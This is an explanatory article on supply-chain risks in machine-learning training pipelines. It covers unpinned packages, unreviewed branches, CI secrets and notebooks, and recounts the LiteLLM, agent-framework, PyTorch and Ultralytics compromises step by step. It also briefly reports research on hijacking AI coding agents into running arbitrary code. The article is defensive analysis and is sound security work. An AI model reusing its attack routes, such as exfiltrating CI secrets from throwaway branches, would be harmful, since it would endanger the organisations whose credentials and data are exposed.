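# Running training code from unreviewed branches, notebooks and unpinned packages: supply-chain risks for machine-learning pipelines

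## What a training pipeline runs, and with whose permissions

A training pipeline is the automated sequence that fetches code and data, builds an environment, trains a machine-learning model and stores the result. Most of the software in that sequence comes from other people, such as colleagues, volunteers who publish free code, and companies that distribute ready-made system images. These sources make up the pipeline's software supply chain. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker alters one of them so that the victim's machines fetch and run the attacker's code.

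### One nightly job

Take an invented company that runs a customer-support chatbot. Every night it fine-tunes the chatbot's model, which means training an existing model a little further on fresh examples. The job has six lines:

1. At 21:00 UTC a scheduler starts the job on a rented GPU machine, inside the container image `trainer:latest`.
2. The job clones the newest commit of the branch `nightly` from the team's repository.
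3. It installs the packages listed in `requirements.txt`, which gives a minimum version for each, for example `agent-framework>=1.26.0`.
4. It executes the notebook `finetune.ipynb` from top to bottom.
5. The notebook reads the starting model and recent customer conversations from the data bucket.
6. The notebook writes the new weights to the weights bucket, from which the chatbot loads its model in the morning.

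The pipeline runner is the service or machine that executes these lines and holds the permissions they use. A container image (line 1) bundles a program with the system software it needs. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), a training image usually contains a machine-learning framework, system libraries and GPU software. Many teams start from a shared base image. When Nvidia patches one of its base images, the environment changes for every training job built on it.

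Line 2 uses terms from Git, the version-control program. A repository holds a project's files and their history. A commit is one recorded state in that history, and a branch is a line of development made of successive commits. Pushing uploads commits to a shared repository, and merging brings one branch's changes into another. On GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, a developer usually proposes a merge through a pull request, where colleagues can read the change and approve it. A tag is a name for a particular commit, often used to mark a release. In the invented company, anyone on the team can push to `nightly` without a second person's approval, so it is an unreviewed branch.

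A package (line 3) is a published bundle of code that other programs can install. Most Python packages come from PyPI, the Python Package Index, a public registry that listed 742,762 libraries in February 2026, according to *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026). Packages need other packages, called dependencies. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025) uses the standard distinction between direct dependencies, which a project declares itself, and indirect (or transitive) dependencies, which are everything those packages require in turn. The file `requirements.txt` lists only the direct dependencies.

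The notebook in line 4 is a document that mixes code, notes and results, which researchers normally run piece by piece while exploring. A bucket is a storage area at a cloud provider. The job needs a secret to open one. A secret is a password, key or token that lets a program act on another system. The nightly job has two, a token for cloning the repository and a cloud key that can read the data bucket and write to the weights bucket. Both are stored in environment variables, which are settings that every program in the job can read.

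The company's other code probably goes through a similar system, continuous integration (CI), which runs tests and builds automatically when code changes. *Characterizing and Predicting the Longest CI Builds in Machine Learning Projects* (Huang, da Costa and colleagues, 2026) explains that on GitHub's CI service, a configuration file called a workflow specifies what should run after an event such as a push or a pull request. Like a training pipeline, a CI runner fetches code and executes it, often with access to secrets.

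### Moving and fixed references

Lines 1 to 5 all name something to fetch, and what the job receives depends on the kind of name.

A moving reference is a name that can stay the same while its content changes. Branches, most tags, the word "latest" and version ranges are moving references. A fixed reference is a name computed from the content by a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. If one byte changes, so does the string, and anyone who has the file can recompute the string and compare it with the reference.

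Git has both kinds. It stores each file, folder and commit as an object whose name is the hash of its contents, usually written as 40 hexadecimal characters, so editing an object changes its name. A commit object records the project's top folder and the commits that came before, so a full commit hash fixes every file and the history behind it. Line 2 of the job names a branch, which is only a pointer to the newest commit and moves forward each time a commit is added.

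All the job's inputs turn out to be moving references:

| Input | Name in the job | Who can change the content | Fixed reference that could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container image | `trainer:latest` | Anyone who can upload to the image registry | Image digest (a hash of the image) |
| Training code and notebook | Branch `nightly` | Anyone who can push to the branch | Full commit hash |
| Direct dependencies | Minimum versions | The publishers of each package | File hash beside an exact version |
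| Indirect dependencies | None | Publishers the team may never have heard of | The same, for every indirect package |
| Starting model and conversations | A path in the data bucket | Anyone who can write to the bucket | Hash of each file |

An exact version number, such as "1.26.0", falls between the two columns of names. It is more stable than a range, but nobody can compute it from a file, so it meets the definition of a fixed reference above only when paired with a hash.

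Line 1 has a recent counterpart in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway through which programs reach many different language models. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 LiteLLM's image tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` pointed to images containing code that steals credentials. Users who pulled those tags that day could receive the code without changing their own configuration.

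Since October 2025, GitHub projects have been able to publish releases whose tags nobody can move or delete (*Immutable releases are now generally available*, 2025), but the protection covers only releases published with that feature switched on. GitHub also lets administrators block any workflow that uses an action, a ready-made step, without pinning it to a full commit hash (GitHub, 2025).

Pinning a file to a hash ensures only that the pipeline gets the same file each time. If the file is malicious, a team that pins it will get the same malicious file every night. Pinning also depends on software that checks what it receives against the hash. In September 2026, *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) described a flaw in four widely used coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code. The owner of a plugin's repository could swap in malicious code even though the user's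 software had pinned the plugin to a commit hash. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that the code they received matched it.

### One set of permissions for all the code

All code in the nightly job runs with the same permissions. When line 5 requests customer conversations, the cloud provider checks the key sent with the request, but not who wrote the function that sent it or whether anyone on the team has read that function. A credential stealer running in the job would therefore get the same access as the training loop.

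The runner cannot distinguish legitimate code from hostile code either. It fetches and executes whatever `nightly` and `requirements.txt` point to, and it executes a hostile line in the notebook like any other. The job contains no record of what the team intended apart from the code itself.

Malicious code in a package can run even if no program ever uses the package, as an attack in November 2026 showed. The target was Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, whose PyPI package is the one named in line 3. According to Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, version 1.26.1 appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC on 17 November with an added credential stealer. A second malicious version followed at 21:08, and both were gone by about 21:30. The package installed a small startup file of a type that Python runs whenever it starts. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft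 agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) points out that such a file runs before the application's own code and inherits every credential on the runner.

The invented job, starting at 21:00, would have installed 1.26.1, the newest version that met its minimum. The stealer would have started when line 4 ran the notebook, with access to both of the job's secrets. The exposure window, the time between a malicious version's publication and its removal, was under an hour, so the same six lines run an hour later would have installed the clean 1.26.0.

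### Who might supply the malicious code

The agent-framework attacker fits the best-known type, an outsider who takes over a package and reaches the job through line 3 without needing access to the company. When Read wrote, nobody had confirmed how this attacker got in, but Microsoft's repository had no release matching 1.26.1 and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. This suggests that someone built the package elsewhere and uploaded it straight to PyPI. A customer who reviewed Microsoft's source code would not have found the problem. The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, but the damage was probably limited because the address that collected the stolen data captured at most 50 requests. Any of those requests could still contain working credentials.

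Someone who has stolen a colleague's token can get in through line 2 with one push to `nightly`, even months after the theft. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reconstructs an attack that used stolen tokens in this way. In May, the project's developers accidentally published a master key. They removed the file from view and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. In October, an attacker used the key to obtain the GitHub token of the organisation's owner, then used that token to push commits to branches of internal repositories. CI ran the commits and exposed further secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. The attacker used one engineer's token to trigger the malicious release and the other's to approve it. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported a much larger campaign, in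 which 4,837 compromised accounts opened pull requests across 61,764 repositories.

An insider may already have the access needed to tamper with training code, without stealing credentials. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former doctoral intern, alleging that he had tampered with the code of an internal model-training project that June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) put the damages claim at 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Fortune (2024) attributed the much larger figure of $10 million to social-media posts, and ByteDance said its official projects were unaffected. The case concerns alleged sabotage of training itself, whereas the package attacks were meant to steal credentials.

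Coding agents add an account that can push code at any hour, possibly with no person watching. The LiteLLM attacker took the owner's token from a platform for coding agents. The platform needed a GitHub token to open pull requests, and its developers had given it the owner's unrestricted token, so whoever controlled the platform controlled the whole organisation. An attacker may not even have to break in to misuse an agent. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports research by Tenet Security into tricking agents into executing arbitrary code. If such an agent can push to `nightly`, any mistake it pushes reaches production that night.

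Commits from someone using a stolen account, an insider or a hijacked agent would look alike in the branch's history, because an authorised account pushed each of them.

### What sets training jobs apart from ordinary builds

Nearly everything so far also applies to a job that compiles a website. Training jobs differ in degree, and in several ways, with better evidence for some of these differences than for others.

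Training pipelines depend on a great deal of software. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, from data collection to serving, each with documented production use. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and pull in 11,508 indirect packages. For every line of code in the chosen projects, indirect dependencies add nearly four more. Across PyPI, *PyPitfall* (2025) found an average of only 2.6 direct dependencies per package, against roughly 97 per project in the reference stack. That comparison exaggerates how unusual machine learning is, because PyPI's average includes hundreds of thousands of packages of every size, while the stack consists of production-grade projects. Most of the stack's indirect packages belong to shared infrastructure, such as container and monitoring software, which other large applications also use. A single fine-tuning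 job needs only part of the stack. The figures show that the dependency trees are large, but they are weaker evidence that machine learning is the reason.

The evidence on duration is firmer. Huang and colleagues examined 269,930 CI builds from 107 open-source machine-learning projects. The longest 18 percent took at least 39 minutes each, used 80 percent of all build time and failed in 39 percent of cases. Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues had earlier compared 93 machine-learning projects with 92 others and found that the machine-learning projects often take longer to build. Their *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) reports a survey of 155 practitioners, 75 percent of whom expected this, for reasons that included model training, heavier computing needs, large data and dependency management. These are test builds, and a full training run on several GPUs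 can last far longer. A job that runs for many hours needs access throughout, and repeating it to check a suspicious result means paying for the hardware again.

Training also requires access to the data. Line 5 of the nightly job has to read customers' messages, which a compiler doesn't need to do. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the systems that build and deploy software around the training run hold credentials for package registries, model registries, container registries and production clusters, and that a single system may publish packages, export models and deploy them. The claim that these jobs have broader access is based on what they need to function, not on a count of the permissions companies actually grant.

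Finally, much training code began as an experiment. Bernardo and colleagues describe moving from proof of concept to production as a central task of machine-learning operations, and habits from the experimental stage tend to persist after the move. They cite a 2022 analysis of 4,031 machine-learning projects on GitHub, only 37 percent of which had adopted CI. In their own comparison, medium-sized machine-learning projects had lower test coverage than comparable software projects. The notebook in line 4 is typical. Someone wrote it to try an idea, the idea worked, and a scheduler now runs it every night.

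The output of training is also harder to verify than ordinary software. With ordinary software, an independent party can often rebuild a program from the same source and compare the hashes to detect tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for trained models because the order in which a GPU schedules its work and the rounding of its arithmetic vary from run to run, and the small differences compound over millions of training steps. Two runs of the nightly job therefore produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with either. If the company suspects Tuesday's model, it can train a clean one on Wednesday, but a mismatch between the two files won't show whether Tuesday's model was tampered with.

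## Running code from unreviewed branches

Most teams require review only when code is merged into the main branch. On GitHub, they enforce this with branch protection, a setting that blocks changes to `main` except through a pull request that a colleague has approved. The setting doesn't restrict what a pipeline runner executes. The runner is given a branch, tag or commit and runs the code it finds there. That code is unreviewed unless a second person has approved the exact commit the runner executes, however strict the rules on `main` are.

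By that definition, a colleague's experimental branch and a stranger's pull request are as unreviewed as the invented company's `nightly`. Approved work also becomes unreviewed again if someone pushes another commit to the pull request after the approval, because nobody has approved the newest version. GitHub can withdraw the approval automatically when this happens, but a team has to turn that setting on.

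A full commit hash doesn't show that code was reviewed, because unreviewed commits have hashes too. GitHub keeps a repository and its forks (copies that other users make under their own accounts) in shared storage, so a request to the original repository for a particular hash can return a commit that exists only in a stranger's fork. A team that wants its runner to execute only reviewed code has to check both that the hash matches and that the commit is in the history of a protected branch.

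### From a push to a running process

Suppose someone on the team pushes a commit to a new branch called `test-7`. GitHub checks the workflow files in that commit's `.github/workflows` folder to see which events trigger them. If one is set to run on pushes to any branch, GitHub queues a job. A runner picks up the job, downloads the commit and executes the steps in the file, with access to any secrets the file names.

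GitHub reads the workflow file from the pushed commit, so whoever pushes the commit controls the code under test, the steps that run and the list of secrets those steps receive. The copy on `main` may be set to run only on pushes to `main`, but someone working on the `test-7` branch can edit that condition there, and GitHub follows the edited copy. In effect, anyone who can push a branch can read every secret available to the repository's workflows.

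The exception is a secret stored in a GitHub environment, a named group of secrets with its own rules. An administrator can reserve an environment for jobs that run from `main`, or require a named person to approve each job before it gets the secrets. Cloud access can be restricted in a similar way when a job exchanges a signed identity token from GitHub for a short-lived credential issued for that job, instead of storing a cloud key. The token names the repository and usually the branch, so the cloud provider can refuse every branch except `main`. If the provider's rule checks only the repository, a job from `test-7` gets the credential too.

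When a pull request comes from a branch in the same repository, GitHub trusts its author and the job can receive secrets, just as after a push. This also applies to coding agents that open pull requests from inside the repository. When the branch is in a fork of a public repository, GitHub by default withholds secrets, issues a read-only token, and requires a maintainer to approve a newcomer's first run. The fork's author can still edit the workflow file, but the job contains little worth stealing.

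Those limits block some harmless chores that need a token with write access, such as labelling a stranger's pull request or commenting on it. GitHub added the trigger `pull_request_target` for these. It uses the workflow file from the project's own repository and supplies secrets even when the pull request comes from a stranger, and the approval setting for newcomers does not apply. This is safe as long as the workflow only handles the pull request as data. If the workflow downloads the stranger's code and runs its tests, or even just installs its dependencies, the stranger's code runs with access to the project's secrets.

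| Event | Who can cause it | Source of the workflow file | Secrets in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to a branch | Anyone with write access | The pushed commit | Yes, except those in a protected environment |
| Pull request from the same repository | Anyone with write access | The proposed merge | Yes, with the same exception |
| Pull request from a fork | Anyone with an account, after approval for newcomers | The proposed merge | None by default |
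| `pull_request_target` | Anyone with an account | The project's default branch | Yes, with the same exception |
| Manual run on a chosen branch | Anyone with write access | The chosen branch | Yes, with the same exception |

Researchers tend to like the manual run in the last row. A colleague presses a button, types a branch name, and the job runs that branch's version of everything.

### Training launchers that accept a Git reference

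Tools that start training jobs can often run code directly from a repository branch. MLflow, an open-source program for tracking and running machine-learning experiments, can run a project from a repository's address, and its `version` parameter accepts either a commit hash or a branch name. Version 2 of the Python toolkit for SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, lets a user specify a repository, a branch and a commit. If the user leaves out the commit, the toolkit uses the newest one on the branch.

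If the invented company adds a `branch` parameter to its nightly job so that researchers can try ideas on real conversations, anyone who can start the job can run their own branch with the job's cloud key. Before the change, running code with that key required permission to push to `nightly`. Someone who can't start the job can still push to a branch that a colleague is about to run. Neither person needs direct permission to read the customer data, because the job reads it under its own account. The launcher checks whether a person may start the job, but typically nothing checks the code in the branch.

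GitHub runs code from strangers' pull requests but withholds secrets from it. This works for most tests but doesn't carry over well to fine-tuning, because the job can't run without its data. The company could give experimental branches a separate copy of the job that uses synthetic conversations and cannot write to the weights bucket. If it uses one job for both experiments and production, every branch gets production access.

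MLflow stores the commit hash of the code with each run. This helps an investigator later determine which code ran, provided the attacker could not alter the record.

### Machines and caches shared between jobs

GitHub's own runners are fresh virtual machines that GitHub discards after one job. Many machine-learning projects also connect their own machines, called self-hosted runners, often because their tests need particular GPUs. Unless the owner sets up such a machine for single use, files remain on its disk between jobs, and a program that one job started may still be running when the next begins. A stranger's job that has no secrets can therefore leave behind a program that steals them from a colleague's later job.

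In 2023 the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan ran unreviewed code on a self-hosted machine that ran tests for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. PyTorch's public repository required approval only for a contributor's first pull request, so they first submitted a small text correction. After the maintainers merged it, the researchers' next pull request ran on the machine without approval. There they collected secrets from later jobs, including tokens for automated accounts with access to more than 90 PyTorch repositories and cloud keys that could upload PyTorch releases. They reported the problem to Meta in August 2023 and published their account in January 2024.

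The maintainers had reviewed and approved the harmless text correction. Because of that approval, GitHub then trusted the contributor's next change.

A cache can carry files from one job to another even when each job runs on a new machine. Workflows save time by storing downloaded packages or compiled files and restoring them in later runs. GitHub lets a job restore caches from its own branch and the default branch, but not from a sibling branch, so code on `test-7` ordinarily cannot plant files in a build of `main`. This protection fails if untrusted code runs in a job on the default branch, because that job can write to a cache that jobs on other branches restore.

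An attacker used this weakness in December 2024 against Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO image-recognition models. Ultralytics had a `pull_request_target` workflow that copied the name of the contributor's branch into a command. The attacker opened pull requests from branches whose names contained commands, which ran in the privileged job and poisoned the cache. The release workflow later restored the cache and built the attacker's code into version 8.3.41, which mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The developers published 8.3.42 as a replacement before they had found the cause, and it contained the same code. Two more malicious versions followed on 7 December. According to PyPI's analysis, the attacker uploaded those with an old PyPI token that the project had not revoked. As in the agent-framework attack, the malicious code never appeared in the main branch.

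GitHub has since closed part of this route. Until December 2025, `pull_request_target` took the workflow file from the pull request's target branch, so an old branch with a flawed workflow stayed exploitable after the team had fixed `main`. GitHub now always takes the file from the default branch. The free tool zizmor, released in late 2024, also makes it easier to check workflow files for mistakes like those Ultralytics made. Neither change affects someone who can already push to the repository, and workflows triggered by a push still use the file from the pushed branch.

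The PyTorch and Ultralytics incidents are good evidence that unreviewed code can get from a stranger's pull request into a project's releases, because the intruders started without stolen credentials. Both incidents involved software testing and publishing rather than training runs, but the same steps would work against a training job that accepts outside branches or shares machines with one that does.

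### The LiteLLM release of 21 October 2026

The LiteLLM attacker started from a much stronger position, with the master key to the Agent Platform, the company's experimental system for coding agents. The key was in a configuration file that someone committed to a public repository on 27 May 2026. The team noticed quickly and force-pushed over the commit, replacing the branch's history with a version that lacked the file.

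A force-push moves the branch to a different commit, but the old commit can remain available to anyone who knows its hash. In the company's account of October, Wang links to the overwritten file by its commit hash. Only revoking the key would have made it useless, and the key stayed valid for another four and a half months.

On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform and extract the organisation owner's GitHub token, which came from GitHub's command-line program. GitHub issues such a token after the user passes two-factor authentication. Wang explains that the token is also exempt from the repeat authentication GitHub otherwise requires before sensitive actions.

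GitHub never displays stored secrets, even to an owner, so the attacker needed a job that would receive the secrets and send them out. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker committed to throwaway branches in two repositories, `litellm` and `litellm-auto`, between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC that evening. Workflows on those branches collected the secrets available to CI and sent them to an outside address. Minutes later the attacker deleted the records of both runs.

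No merge rules applied, because the attacker never proposed a merge. The jobs exposed the tokens of the two engineers, who had maintainer rights, as well as tokens for several other internal systems. According to Wang, the attacker searched those systems mainly for keys to the paid language-model services that LiteLLM connects to.

The attacker, who now controlled several identities, tried to make the repository that controls LiteLLM's releases fetch the package from a different source. The repository restricted approvals heavily, and this time the attacker could not get the change approved for merging. The attacker then used the owner's token to bypass and disable the restrictions and pushed the change directly. According to The Hacker News, the new source was a lookalike repository under the name `Berri-AI` instead of the company's real `BerriAI`.

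The attacker still needed approval for a release. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release between them, so that releases and bug fixes could go out faster. The two stolen tokens were therefore enough. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax or remove the rule anyway. The company believes that the attacker preferred to use separate identities because they left less conspicuous traces in the audit log.

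| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and redirects the release pipeline |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
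| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines version 1.107.0 |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or repointing the affected image tags |

The exposure window was about 1 hour 45 minutes for the package and just over 2 hours 30 minutes for the images. The window was longer for the images because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

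*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the cloud-security company Wiz that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times in that short window, or roughly 475 times a minute. The number of affected organisations is probably far smaller, since one automated build system can download the same package many times a day. There is firmer evidence that credentials were stolen. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. PyPI had quarantined the package more than two hours earlier, but this did not protect credentials already taken. When Martin wrote, on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

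LiteLLM first responded by locking its public registries and removing every account from its GitHub organisation except one that it was confident the attacker had not touched. It then acted as if the attacker had every token, key and authenticator the organisation owned.

The incident is weaker evidence about unreviewed branches than the PyTorch or Ultralytics incidents. Someone with an owner's token can disable branch protection, change environment rules and approve almost anything, so stricter branch controls might only have slowed this attacker down. The throwaway branches did make the theft quick and quiet. The attacker used them to turn one stolen identity into three in about a minute, and the company's account mentions no alarm in the eleven days before the release. If an administrator had restricted the secrets to `main`, the attacker would have had to change that setting first, which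 would have left an entry in the audit log.

### Why the hardening after March did not hold

LiteLLM had rebuilt much of its pipeline that spring, after attackers used a compromised security scanner in its CI to steal publishing credentials and upload two malicious versions on 24 March. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that within three days the company replaced or deleted the affected keys, removed roughly 6,000 open branches, and set up branches to be deleted automatically after merging into `main`. It also pinned all its GitHub Actions, began to do the same for its second CI service, CircleCI, and added the workflow checker zizmor.

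Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blamed the March theft partly on a CI environment that all steps shared and that held long-lived publishing credentials in its environment variables. They proposed running unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, and replacing stored publishing credentials with short-lived ones. By 30 March, LiteLLM had released version 1.83.0, the first release from a new pipeline with isolated environments and what its *Security Update* calls "stronger security gates".

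Set against the events of October, these measures mostly guarded other entrances:

- **Deleting 6,000 branches** removed old code and old workflow files that someone might have triggered. It did not stop anyone with write access from creating a branch, and the attacker created new ones.
- **Pinning actions** protects a workflow when an outsider alters a step that the workflow borrows. The October attacker wrote the workflow and could leave the pinned steps alone.
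- **Replacing keys** in March could not help with a key that leaked in May. LiteLLM opened its managed agents platform for public preview on 8 May, six weeks after the clean-up, as LiteLLM's list of posts records.
- **Isolating the publishing job** keeps a compromised test away from publishing credentials. In October, however, CI jobs in ordinary repositories could still reach two engineers' personal login tokens, and those tokens could start and approve a release.
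- **Short-lived publishing credentials** leave less for an intruder to steal. The attacker had no need to steal any, because the company's own pipeline did the publishing.

The plans for testing releases also failed. LiteLLM's *April Townhall Updates* defined a stable release as one intended to pass every automated check, a manual check and seven days of production testing. On 21 October, the image tag `main-stable` pointed to malicious code released that same day. Either the company had dropped the practice by then, or nothing in the registry enforced it.

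The March measures all limit the damage that other people's code can do inside CI, which was how the March attackers got in. In October the attacker held an administrator's identity, and an administrator could switch off the main controls in the way. The physical device in the office was a partial exception because nobody could copy it along with a token, but the rule requiring it was also a setting that an administrator could change.

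On 30 October LiteLLM published another post, *What we are changing after October 21*, explaining what had failed and why the earlier hardening had not prevented it. LiteLLM signs its releases so that users can check that they come from the company. Since 15 November it has done this without a stored signing key, so an intruder can no longer steal one. The October attacker did not need to steal a key, because the release pipeline signed the malicious version.

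## Notebooks as production training code

Line 4 of the invented company's nightly job executes `finetune.ipynb`, a Jupyter notebook. Jupyter's *The Notebook file format* defines a notebook as structured text (JSON) containing a list of cells. A code cell holds source code, the outputs from its last run, and a counter showing when it ran relative to other cells. Other cells hold explanatory text. A separate process, the kernel, executes the code and keeps every variable in memory until someone restarts it, so a cell can use variables set by cells that ran before it.

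Using notebooks as production training code creates security risks. The saved code can differ from the code that produced a model, changes to the notebook are hard to review, and a cell can install packages that the project's dependency file doesn't list.

### Saved code and executed code

Users can run notebook cells in any order, run a cell several times, and edit or delete it afterwards. The kernel keeps the effects of everything that ran, so a deleted cell's variables, for example, stay in memory, which *Plainbook* (2026) calls hidden state. *Fine-Grained Lineage for Safer Notebook Interactions* (2020) points out that users generally can't reconstruct these past actions from what is on the screen.

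Suppose a researcher writes a notebook with four cells. Cell 1 loads 10,000 conversations, which customers have rated from 1 to 5, into `rows`. The later cells keep the 6,000 rated 4 or higher and train a model on them. She then decides that the filter is too strict, changes the 4 to a 2, and reruns cells 2, 3 and 4 without reloading the data. But `rows` now holds only the 6,000 conversations from the first run, so the looser filter can't restore the others.

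| Cell | Saved code | Saved counter | Conversations in her session | Conversations in a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `rows = load("conversations")` | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | `rows = rows[rows.rating >= 2]` | 4 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | `model = finetune(rows)` | 5 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| 4 | `save(model, "weights")` | 6 | 6,000 | 9,000 |

The team tests the saved weights, approves them, and schedules the notebook. That night's job starts with an empty kernel and trains on 3,000 poorly rated conversations that the tested model was not trained on. The job raises no error, and no attack is involved.

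A jump in a notebook's execution counters from 1 to 4 shows that other code ran in between, but an investigator can't conclude much from it. *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) found at least one such gap in 76.90 percent of the notebooks whose execution order was clear. An insider could run a cell that copies customer data, delete the cell, and leave a gap like those in most other notebooks. Anyone who can edit the file can also change the counters, or restart the kernel and rerun every cell to get a clean sequence.

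Hidden state sometimes causes an obvious failure. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar, 2025) describes a deep-learning tutorial that calls `softmax()`. The tutorial's text says the function is provided, but the file doesn't contain it. The saved output is valid, so the author's kernel must still have had the function in memory. In a fresh kernel, that cell stops with an error, which alerts the user, unlike the change in the training data above, which raises no error.

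### Changes that are hard to review

Reviewers normally look at a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files. A notebook file stores outputs alongside the code, with images saved as long strings of encoded text. Running the notebook again changes its execution counters, and often its outputs, even if the code stays the same. About half of the executed notebooks in Pimentel and colleagues' sample contained an image. One changed line of code can therefore be hard to spot in a diff made up mostly of encoded images, and GitHub doesn't display very large diffs until the reviewer asks for them.

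Reviewers can open the notebook in Jupyter instead of reading the raw file, but they may still miss code. The notebook format has a `source_hidden` setting that hides a cell's code from view but doesn't stop the kernel from executing it.

The stored outputs also do not show that the code beside them works. They are ordinary text that anyone with access to the file can edit, and one file can mix outputs from several sessions. Stored outputs can also leak data. If a cell previews a table of customer conversations, the preview becomes part of the file. Once someone commits the file, those messages are in the repository's history, where they can remain available after a force-push, as the LiteLLM key did.

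### Installs inside cells

A cell can install packages with a command such as `!pip install` or `%pip install`. In the nightly job, that command would run after line 3 had processed `requirements.txt` and would not change the file, so a tool that checks only that file would miss the package. If the command doesn't specify a version, the installer normally picks the newest one.

Suppose the company had pinned everything in `requirements.txt` to exact versions and hashes, but left out `agent-framework` because a notebook cell installed it. If that cell had run during the attack of 17 November, it would have fetched a malicious version despite the pinned file.

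People put install commands in a notebook's first cell because the notebook format has no standard field for listing packages, and a colleague who receives only the notebook wouldn't otherwise know what to install. Of the 863,878 notebooks that Pimentel and colleagues tried to run, only 13.72 percent came from repositories with a standard dependency file.

Cloud services support installing packages from inside notebooks. Databricks' *Notebook task for jobs* gives two ways to install libraries for code on its serverless machines, through a settings pane or with `%pip install` in the notebook. When Amazon's SageMaker Unified Studio runs a notebook in the background, it repeats any `!pip install` commands in the cells, according to AWS's *Schedule notebook runs in Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio*.

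### How scheduled notebook jobs work

Papermill is an open-source program that runs notebooks unattended. According to nteract's *papermill Documentation* (2026), it reads the source notebook, inserts any values supplied for that run, executes the cells, and writes the results to a separate output notebook. It puts the supplied values in a new cell directly after the one tagged `parameters`, or at the top if no cell has that tag. The kernel starts empty, so nothing from a researcher's session carries over.

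The large clouds offer the same thing as a service. SageMaker Studio uses Papermill for its notebook jobs (AWS, *Constraints and considerations*). In June 2026, Amazon added notebook scheduling to SageMaker Unified Studio and listed model retraining among the uses (AWS News, *Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio now supports notebook scheduling*, 2026).

The services differ in which copy of the notebook they run. When a user runs a notebook in the background in SageMaker Unified Studio, the service takes a snapshot of its current state, which may not match any commit. In Google's BigQuery, edits save automatically, but a schedule keeps running the last deployed version, according to Google Cloud's *Schedule notebooks*. An unfinished edit therefore doesn't reach production until someone deploys it, but that can be the person who made it, so deployment doesn't amount to review. For Colab Enterprise,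 Google's hosted notebook service, Google Cloud's *Schedule a notebook run* includes a sample configuration that specifies a particular commit.

Databricks can run a notebook from its workspace or from a Git repository, and recommends the repository for production. Databricks' *Use Git with Lakeflow Jobs* says that a job can name a branch, a tag or a commit. If the job names a branch, each run fetches the latest commit on that branch and records its hash. The same guide suggests an automated workflow that copies the main branch to a branch called `release-candidate` every hour, so that jobs can share cached files. The workflow doesn't require anyone to review the code before copying it.

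According to Databricks' *Manage identities, permissions, and privileges for Lakeflow Jobs*, a job runs by default with the privileges of whoever created it, even if someone else starts it. As with the `branch` parameter in the nightly job, anyone who can edit the notebook can therefore use it to read data they have no direct permission to see. Databricks recommends running production jobs under a service principal, an account that belongs to an application rather than a person, and giving edit rights only to people trusted to change production code.

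Google lets the user run the job with personal credentials or a service account. On SageMaker Studio, the job can use the researcher's usual role or a separate one, but a separate role can still have broad access. For teams that use separate roles, AWS's *Set up policies and permissions for Studio* provides an example policy to add to both. The policy allows reading, writing and deleting objects in every storage bucket. AWS tells customers to review it and restrict it if they need to.

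### What the reproducibility studies measured

To test whether saved notebooks still work, Pimentel and colleagues collected about 1.4 million from GitHub repositories created between 2013 and April 2018. They tried to run the 863,878 Python notebooks with a clear execution order, following the saved cell counters and allowing five minutes each. Only 24.11 percent finished without an error, and 4.03 percent produced the stored results. The most common causes of failure were missing packages, undefined names and missing files. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that in a later extension of the study, trying different cell orders raised the share with matching results from 4.90 to 15.04 percent without changes to the code.

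Notebooks attached to published research ran no more reliably. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) re-ran 10,388 notebooks whose declared dependencies they could install. Of these, 1,203 ran without errors, including 879 that gave results identical to the originals.

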